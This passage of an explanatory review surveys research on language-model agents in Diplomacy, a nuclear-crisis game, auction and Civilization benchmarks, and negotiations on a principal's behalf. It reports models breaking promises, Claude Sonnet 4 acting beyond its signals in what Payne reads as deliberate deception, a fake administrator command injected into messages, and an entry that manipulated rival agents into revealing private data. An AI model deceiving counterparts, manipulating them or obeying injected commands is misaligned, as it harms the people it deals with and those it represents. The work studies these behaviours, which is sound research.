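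An earlier set of games, from *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024), combined vetoes with hidden preferences. Six agents negotiated several issues in a building project. Each had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. A deal needed the agreement of five of the six parties, including both parties with a veto. Because each party's result is its score for the final deal, eloquence improves that result only if it changes the terms. GPT-3.5 and small models mostly failed, and GPT-4 did better but still fell short. The researchers also tested games with greedy agents and saboteurs. The models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the format. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026), for example, bases its games on real negotiations.

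### Cicero chose its moves first and its words second

The board game Diplomacy has been the main test of alliances for AI. Seven players each run a European power before the First World War and compete for a majority of 34 territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, where no promise is binding, then all reveal their orders at once. A lone unit usually can't dislodge another, so an attack needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player.

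In Meta's program Cicero (2022), a planning engine chose a set of moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit them. This reverses the usual order in a language-model agent, where the model writes text and the harness extracts a move from it. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's success at Diplomacy came from skilled negotiation. It used 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. The supply centre counts are clearer evidence of its skill. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did in all seven countries, although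 the lead ranged from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and read Cicero's plans from its logs. A suggestion counted as successful if the listener made the suggested move and had not already planned it.

| Sender | Listener | Successful suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
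| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when the listener was human, but hardly more persuasive when the listener was Cicero. Cicero's messages may therefore have persuaded human players less mainly because of who sent them. The players knew at least one program was in the game, and by the end they were fairly good at spotting it. They thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

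Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did. The researchers' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the flagged cases were false alarms, so the comparison is rough. People also admitted to lying in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero (273 messages) and 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 messages).

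Another experiment restricted what Cicero could say. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, three of the seven could send messages: normal ones, bare statements about moves, or random messages from old games. Compared with random messages, the best kind of real communication gained a player 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. This suggests that Cicero's planning won most of its games, though it doesn't show that people would have tolerated a Cicero that talked nonsense. The ten-minute limit on each round of talks probably helped Cicero too, since a program can write to six players much faster than a person can.

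When people play Diplomacy against each other, negotiation tactics seem to be associated with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labelled messages from a large collection of human games for eight tactics, then compared them with each player's gain in supply centres that year. All eight were associated with larger gains, most strongly discussing specific moves (r = 0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest, and a player who is doing well may simply have more allies to write to. The researchers also found that training a language model on human messages made its tactics more like people's. A developer would still have to check whether the model then gained more territory.

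### General-purpose models at the same table

Newer language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planning engine, for instance if they are trained for the game. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that played without negotiation between players against a pool of earlier programs, including Cicero with its search turned off. It won 22.3% of its games, whereas an average player among seven would win about 14%.

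In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models with no such training play the full game. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. A model that survived to 1925 got 25 points plus one for every supply centre, and a win added a point for each year left. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Gemma 3 12B last with 29.4, barely more than France would score by surviving with only its starting centres. The top six models were within about three points of each other, too close to rank reliably. France was the strongest country in Cicero's games, so playing it may have raised every model's score.

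Models that people rate highly on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now known as LMArena, tended to do better on the benchmark (r = 0.65). But much of the skill it measured was fairly basic. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and many models left their units standing still with "hold" orders. A prompt that pushed models to attack cut Mistral-Small's share of hold orders from 58.9% to 24.1% and raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10. Because the prompt can change results this much, a low score with the ordinary prompt is weak evidence of whether a model understands its rivals.

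Duffy and colleagues also used a language model to find promises in four models' messages and check them against those models' next orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

| Model | Stay neutral | Don't attack each other | Attack together | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
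| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The researchers suggest that the models kept the promises that required little of them and broke those that limited their freedom. It is at least as likely that the models failed to keep the promises that were harder to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correctly written order, and the models often got support orders wrong. The researchers counted failing to act as breaking a promise, so their check can't distinguish deliberate betrayal from mistakes, though either would have let down an ally who needed the support.

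*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how models change when they train on Diplomacy through reinforcement learning, including that they make fewer invalid orders and have fewer early collapses. If these are right, part of any improvement will come from competence with the rules, which researchers should measure separately from better diplomacy.

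Negotiating may even have held o3 back. The model beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points in games without negotiation but by only 0.65 in games with it, though the change in its lead is within the margin of error. Duffy and colleagues propose that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from allies.

In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying improved a power's attitude 11% of the time, more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command, inserted into a message, worked 31% of the time. An attempt counted as a success if the listener changed how it labelled its relationship with Turkey, but a listener can relabel an enemy as neutral and still attack it. The fake command raises a separate concern because it bypassed the listener's judgment.

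### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

Diplomacy players have to guess whether a promise is sincere. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made sincerity easier to measure by having models announce an action and then choose one, even if it differed from the announcement. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. There was no third party, so the games tested threats and reputation but not alliances.

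Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models didn't see, with 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for limited nuclear use and 1,000 for all-out war. An action counted as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points.

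| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Predictions within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |

Claude's average doesn't show how much its behaviour varied by level. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but between 200 and 500 points it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. Its opponents didn't adapt, although their prompts listed its recent signals next to its actions. Payne interprets this pattern as deliberate deception after a period of building trust. But according to the more detailed of the paper's two descriptions, neither side saw the other's signal until both had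 acted, so a false signal could affect the sender's later reputation but couldn't mislead anyone about the current turn. Some mismatches may also have been accidents, since the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action above what the model had chosen.

The predictions were good enough to be useful. Claude, the best predictor, also won the most games against other models (8 of 12), and Gemini, the worst, won the fewest (4 of 12). With three models, that ordering could easily be luck. The size of the errors is also hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

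The errors that mattered most came at the end of games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly by holding back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one game, it signalled 350 on turn 18 but acted at only 80. On turn 19, it chose a nuclear campaign at 725, which an accident raised to 1,000. Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats.

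Gemini had learned GPT-5.2's reputation correctly but applied it when it no longer held. As in the example with Ana, a player with few rounds left has little reason to protect a reputation, and the opponent should expect that. Deadlines may not be the whole explanation, because Payne didn't run the same scenarios with and without them, and the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one of them, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

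Opponents reduced their aggression after 27% of the 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". We don't know how often they would have done so anyway, so we can't tell whether the threats helped, hurt or had no effect. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but the rules discouraged conceding. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model that conceded would have given up territory for nothing unless its opponent also conceded.

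### Auctions where the money goes to a rival

Power can also shift without any threats. In *Cattle Trade*, a benchmark based on a card game, four players collect sets of four animal cards through auctions and private trades. Müller and Müller (2026) ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three simple programs. The agents couldn't talk to each other.

A player's final score is

score = (total value of completed sets) × (number of completed sets)

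This makes the same card worth very different amounts to different players. A player who holds the cow and horse sets has (800 + 1,000) × 2 = 3,600 points. Adding the goats, worth 350, raises the score to 2,150 × 3 = 6,450, a gain of 2,850. A player with no other sets would gain 350. Anyone holding the missing goat therefore has much more leverage over the first player than over the second.

In an auction, the highest bidder normally pays the player selling the card, so overpaying also strengthens a competitor. The seller can instead keep the card by paying the bidder the same amount. In a private trade, one player places money face down and challenges another for a card that both collect. The opponent can take the money unseen and give up the card, or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth zero, so a player can bluff by offering a pile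 of them.

The table gives the results for the six models that played 28 games each against three programs, where an average player would win 25%. The other columns come from a partly different set of games that also included matches between models.

| Player | Wins against three programs | Points per coin spent | Offers worth zero | Bids raised with no rival bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 1.77 | 8.8% | 21.7% |
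| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 50.0% | 1.46 | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.3% | 0.74 | 15.2% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 10.7% | 0.70 | 17.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% | 0.69 | 15.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0% | 0.23 | 25.7% | 78.5% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | – | 1.55 | 27.0% | 58.7% |

Müller and Müller conclude that efficient spending separated winners from losers. Their main measure of efficiency is partly circular, because it divides a player's score by what the player spent, and the score also decides who wins. The players' behaviour is more specific evidence. Gemini 3 Flash bid an average of 0.26 times a set's value early in the game and 2.49 times late in the game, when a card could complete a set. The program TrackerAgent followed a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite bid about twice the set's value throughout and ran out of money, and it once challenged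 an opponent for a goose when it had no money cards.

The more striking mistakes explain less about how well players did. DeepSeek once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 while nobody bid against it. But TrackerAgent also raised without a rival bid more than half the time and did well, while Claude Haiku rarely did so and did badly. Even the player that most often bid more than its total money did so in only 1.2% of auctions.

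TrackerAgent's advantage came from remembering what everyone could see. It counted cards, estimated how much money its opponents had left, and bid just above what they could afford. Most of the models lost to TrackerAgent, although they received the same information. Gemini 3 Flash came closest to using that information similarly, bluffing against players who had run out of money and making large offers to those who could pay. The researchers set all the models to reason only briefly, so stronger models with more time may well avoid these errors.

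### Leading on everything except the way to lose

In the Civilization games, players build empires over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, such as through science, culture, diplomacy or conquest. A player can therefore lead in trade and territory while a rival approaches victory by another route.

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), a blog post by a developer who builds AI for governments, describes a game of Civilization VI played by an AI agent. The agent had the leading trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach, but French culture had been spreading through the map's cities for about a hundred turns before the agent noticed. By then it had no peaceful way to stop France, so it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse. France still won, though not through the cultural victory the agent was trying to prevent.

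The developer blames the way the agent saw the game. A person sees the map, the notifications and the moving units all at once, but the agent had 76 tools and learned only what it asked for, so it missed any threat it didn't ask about. In another game, it built a strong lead in science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns, even though it had tools to track religion and instructions to use them. OpenAI's o3 made a similar mistake in the persuasion game when it began arguing before asking what its listener wanted. These are single games, chosen because they make good stories, so they can't show how often an agent overlooks a rival.

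*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from 307 eight-player games of Civilization V with seven models. Every turn, the model received a report that included each player's progress toward victory, so it didn't have to ask for this information. It set the overall strategy, and the game's built-in AI moved the units. No model consistently beat the built-in AI's own rule-based strategy, which had a rating of 1500. The best four combinations of model and setup scored between 1491 and 1503. A version that chose technologies and policies at random scored 1339, so the models' choices did help.

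Extra summaries of the military, economic and diplomatic situation raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen 3.5's by 75, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99. A weaker model wrote these summaries. With them, Sonnet kept to the same plan and spent even more of its time pursuing a scientific victory (78%, up from 65%).

The researchers also had trouble measuring who was ahead. The game's own score predicted military victories fairly well but other victories poorly, so an agent that tracks only the score leader will miss some of its most dangerous rivals. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model to estimate each player's chance of winning from 23 features of the game. Even then, the player who had looked strongest over the whole game failed to win 146 of 551 games.

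Most models changed the kind of victory they were pursuing between two and six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. Frequent changes aren't necessarily good, since a plan needs time to work. But the models mostly switched when their estimated chance of winning was already low, which left little time for the new plan.

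## Bargaining: what the agent obtains and what its principal notices

In a two-party negotiation, neither side can ally with a third player, so each side's leverage comes mainly from what it could get elsewhere, which it usually keeps private. When an AI agent negotiates for a person or firm, its principal, the principal has a further problem because it sees the deal the agent made but not the deals the agent could have made.

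### One deal, worked through

Suppose a florist wants to buy a used van. The seller won't go below £6,000, because a dealer has offered that much, and the florist won't go above £7,000, because a similar van costs that much elsewhere. These limits are their reservation prices. The £1,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain the two can divide if they make a deal. At a price of £6,300, the seller gains £300 and the florist gains £700. Haggling over the price changes only each side's share of the surplus, and negotiation researchers call it claiming value.

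The two can also find terms that increase the total value of the deal. Suppose having the van by Friday is worth an extra £400 to the florist, and handing it over early costs the seller £100.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Florist's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6,300, delivery in two weeks | £300 | £700 | £1,000 |
| £6,500, delivery by Friday | £400 | £900 | £1,300 |
| £6,900, delivery in two weeks | £900 | £100 | £1,000 |
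| No deal | £0 | £0 | £0 |

All three deals leave the florist better off than no deal, so a test that counts only agreements would score them equally. If the florist pays £6,900, they may not realise that £6,300 was possible, because only the seller knows about the dealer's offer.

### Slow agreements and loss-making ones

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a more complicated deal, in which a buyer and a seller must agree on both a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. Their prompts stated the payoffs and the rules but not the best strategy.

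The surplus depends on demand. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. The buyer can expect to sell about 76 of them, because demand sometimes falls short, so the surplus is 76 × $60 − 80 × $30, or about $2,160. When demand is low, the best order is 40 units, expected sales are about 36, and the surplus is about $960.

A buyer with high demand can therefore gain by pretending demand is low, but only if its bargaining position is weak. Suppose the seller can claim 87% of whatever surplus it thinks there is. An honest buyer keeps 13% of $2,160, or about $280. A buyer who pretends demand is low gets 40 units for about $2,035, resells them all for $2,400 and keeps $365. If the seller could claim only half the surplus, the buyer would earn $1,080 by being honest but only $720 by pretending.

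How much each side can claim depends on its patience, which the prompts set by giving each agent a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a gain loses 10% of its value with each round of delay. In equilibrium, a buyer who makes the first offer settles immediately. A seller who goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that ends the negotiation in the second round. The average negotiation takes 1.25 rounds.

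The next table covers the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. The tiers are relative to each company's own range of models.

| Tier | Reached a deal | Rounds | Surplus realised | Surplus after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
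| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

The models nearly always agreed and found most of the surplus, but they took more than twice as many rounds as needed. The strongest models wrote the best contracts but took the longest, so stronger and weaker models score almost the same once delay is penalized. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because two programs can exchange offers in seconds. The loss from delay would be this large only if each round had a substantial downside, such as waiting for a manager's approval.

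Some of the delay came from poor opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither type of buyer. Buyers also seem to have feigned low demand strategically but at the wrong times. High-demand buyers feigned low demand more often than low-demand buyers feigned high demand, but they did it least when they were impatient, which is when it would have helped most.

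The loss-making contracts are a more serious failure, because the prompts told both agents to reject them. Nearly all involved GPT-4o-mini (36.2% of its negotiations) or Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models that don't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also in the weakest tier but does reason, and its rate was 2.9%. The two models that don't reason are also the oldest, so Liang and Xu can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of age.

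Buyers made 109 of the 138 errors, probably because their calculation is harder. A low-demand buyer who multiplies 40 units by $60 gets $2,400 and might accept a price of $2,300. But that buyer can expect to sell only 36 units and take in $2,160.

### Who gets the larger share

The buyer's and seller's shares of the surplus depended heavily on which company made the model. This table gives the buyer's share when each model bargained with itself.

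| Provider | Strongest | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.9% | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| Google | 53.9% | 51.4% | 44.3% |
| Alibaba | 91.4% | 66.8% | 52.7% |

Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model, got 91.4% as a buyer. This could mean that it is a very tough buyer or a very soft seller, and having it bargain with itself can't show which. Liang and Xu therefore had the strongest models from the three companies bargain with one another. The figure for Qwen3-Max as a buyer is calculated from their results for each pairing.

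| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | about 60% | 27.3% |

So Qwen3-Max is mainly a soft seller. A firm that tested it only against itself would greatly overestimate how well it buys.

Liang and Xu conclude that a provider's bargaining style can outweigh its models' capability. That is plausible, but one company's best model isn't necessarily as capable as another's. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2.

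The providers stayed in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers, although the agreement rate fell slightly, from 98.9% to 96.4%. Persuasive wording therefore doesn't explain the differences between providers, which must come at least partly from the offers their models make and accept.

The models also pulled the split toward equality. In equilibrium, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets about 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40%. A patient buyer facing a very impatient seller gets about 91% in equilibrium, but the models' buyers got 71%. A principal in a weak position might welcome this, but one in a strong position would get less money than it could have.

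Even so, patience affected the split more than the model's tier did. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the variation they could explain to patience, but their analysis explained only about 15% of all the variation in the buyer's share, and it left out the provider.

### A market for real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which, unlike in those negotiations, people owned the goods and had to live with the result. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform. The employees could not step in.

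The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. People later exchanged their belongings according to one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

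| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average person sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, and having Opus would have been worth about $14 to them. In an extreme case, an Opus agent asked $75 for a worn folding bike, received an offer of $55 and settled at $65. In another version of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

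People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when they saw them side by side. This split could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus.

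There are several possible reasons for this. Someone who sees only one price can find either $65 or $38 reasonable for a worn bike. Participants who compared whole bundles may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars, so they may have noticed the difference without minding it. Complaints from the two sides also cancel out on the fairness scale, so an average near 4 could mean that everyone thought the deals were fair, or that equal numbers felt cheated in opposite directions.

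Anthropic tested its own models on staff who had volunteered. The company sells both models and benefits from evidence that the stronger one gets better deals. Trading ping-pong balls with colleagues is also a gentler test than a commercial market. And because the deals weren't randomly assigned, Opus's advantage may have come partly from finding better opportunities rather than from haggling.

Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference. Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for an aggressive approach. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the company found no significant effect on the selling price. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers did not pay less.

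### When instructions matter

A much larger experiment found that instructions do matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition organised at MIT, in which people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents conducted 180,098 negotiations. Some were about a single price, such as the price of a chair. Others covered several issues in a rental agreement or a job offer, so the two sides could create value by trading concessions.

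The researchers compared the results with how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left a better impression. They earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues, but got worse terms in the deals they reached. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal.

The scoring rules help explain why warmth helped. In the negotiations with several issues, an agent got 500 points for no deal and up to 3,500 for a deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its deals at an average of 1,800 points, while a dominant agent closes 70% at an average of 2,000. The warm agent averages 1,670 points overall and the dominant one 1,550. If the score for no deal were higher, the dominant agent could have the higher average.

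The prompt that earned the most points in these negotiations told the agent to work out its priorities, its limits and the other side's likely aims before the talks, and not to reveal that reasoning. It didn't rely on warmth or dominance alone. Another entry claimed a lot of value by manipulating rival agents into disclosing private information, but it left such a bad impression that its overall ranking suffered.

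This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, because the two experiments varied different things. Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results can't show whether a better model would have mattered more than a better prompt. Vaccaro and colleagues also chose that model partly because it followed prompts faithfully in a pilot test. Prompts probably have more influence on such a model than on one with strong bargaining tendencies.

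The instructions also differed. The contestants tested their prompts, got feedback and revised them, whereas many of the employees made a single request in a short interview. Asking an agent to "negotiate hard" changes its tone without specifying what it should offer or when it should walk away.

The smaller experiment may also have missed a real effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3 less to $4.50 more. An aggressive instruction could therefore have saved buyers as much as having Opus did without producing a statistically significant result.

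One weakness of the competition is that people chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. Researchers could settle the question by giving several models the same set of prompts and comparing how much each change affects the outcome. Liang and Xu did part of this with nine models, and found that changing the discount factors in the prompt shifted the buyer's share by about 30 percentage points on average. Instructions can therefore matter a lot when they change what an outcome is worth to the agent.

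### Budgets, private limits and first offers

An agent can fail its principal even when the other side bargains without skill. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in negotiations over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and o3 in 2.7%. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current agents behave, but the ways they failed are still instructive.

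GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget in only 0.4% of cases, but in Liang and Xu's experiment it accepted loss-making contracts in 33.9% of its negotiations as a buyer. The budget was stated in the prompt, whereas the buyers in that experiment had to calculate the most they could afford to pay. The model seems to obey a limit it is given but to be bad at calculating one itself.

Agents also gave away information they should have kept private. The prompts told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many disclosed it as soon as the seller asked. Sellers then aimed for that figure even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers agreed to pay it. In the van example, an agent that mentions the florist's £7,000 limit gives the seller a reason to hold out for nearly all of it.

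Keeping everything secret can also leave both sides worse off. If the florist's agent never mentions that Friday matters, the two sides can't create the extra £300. A good negotiator reveals the priorities that make a better deal possible but conceals the limit that would help the other side claim more of it. Sometimes revealing even the limit is harmless. The agent that wanted the folding bike announced that it could spend up to $100, but every participant had the same budget, so the seller learned little.

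Large budgets caused a problem that is harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues told buyers to get the lowest possible price, but agents with more to spend tended to accept the seller's price once it was within budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. The principal sees that the purchase is under budget and has no obvious reason to complain.

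When the two agents were unequal, the weaker one's principal got a worse price. Weaker buyers paid a strong seller about 2% more than a strong buyer would have, and weaker sellers received up to 14% less from a strong buyer. The 14% is the fall in the average price, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. Because the seller's costs didn't change, profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. The average sale was over $1 million, so the property deals dominate these figures.

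An agent can also lose by failing to look for another offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly by researchers at Microsoft, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and deal with the businesses' agents. A customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, a complete order at $18 gains the customer $22. An order at $15 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer wanted loses $15.

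All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If real agents behaved like this, businesses would have more reason to answer fast than to lower their prices.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more options talk to more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposal is more likely to be bad.

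The agents did much better when they didn't have to search for businesses themselves. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total when they saw only the three businesses that best matched the request. Much of the loss therefore came from finding and comparing offers, which a test with a single counterpart would not measure.

### What the rate of deals leaves out

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark for finding where agents lose money. The agent negotiates against a program whose reservation price, urgency and attitude are hidden from it. The researchers know all three, so they can calculate what the agent could have gained. Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 price negotiations. In a third of these, no deal was possible because the seller's lowest acceptable price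 was above the buyer's highest.

The main score is the share of the surplus that the agent claims when a deal is possible. It is the product of two other measures:

share claimed overall = rate of deals × average share claimed per deal

The benchmark also records how often an agent agrees when it should walk away, how often it breaks the rules, and how inaccurate its stated beliefs about the counterpart are. The table shows six of the models and a simple rule that moves 30% closer to its own limit with every offer.

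| Agent | Rate of deals | Share claimed per deal | Share claimed overall | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 |
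| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | – |

Doubao closed the most deals of any model but claimed far less than Claude Opus 4.6. The simple rule closed just as many and claimed even less. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the rule, which is another reason to be careful with the MIT results, because a good prompt could greatly improve a model that bargains this badly without help.

The negotiations were about a single price, so these scores mostly measure how well an agent claims value. They can't show whether an agent would have thought of offering to deliver the van by Friday.

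Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee good terms. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of all 13 models but was only average at claiming surplus. Zhang and colleagues also gave some models the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden state in every round. This closed 18% of the gap to a near-optimal program for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Grok 4.20, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the correct probabilities than without them.

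Telling the models the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and attitude helped the stronger ones much more. Some of that gain came from information no negotiator could have worked out, so their earlier shortfall wasn't all due to poor reasoning. But GPT-4o-mini's shortfall barely shrank even when it had all this information. Its main problem was choosing what to do, as it was for the open models that Sobotka and colleagues tested on simpler games.

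Friendly or threatening language also cost the models money. In some versions of the test, the counterpart's messages reflected its real attitude, and in others they revealed little. All 13 models claimed less surplus when the messages were informative, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points, and the loss was statistically significant for nine of them. Informative messages should have helped the models, or at worst made no difference, and the wording never changed the price that the program had already chosen. According to Zhang and colleagues, the agents conceded too much to a warm counterpart and responded badly to pressure, which fits Maloo's prediction that models will concede to an aggressive opponent.

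In a further test, the agents bought goods for resale in 192 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 earned a total of $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best of the simple rules. It missed 29% of the available profit, while the rule missed 50% and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. The weakest agents all had average margins of about 26%, although the shares of available profit they missed differed by tens of percentage points. A principal who looked only at margins would have had little reason to prefer one of these agents to another.

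## Ways to improve strategic play

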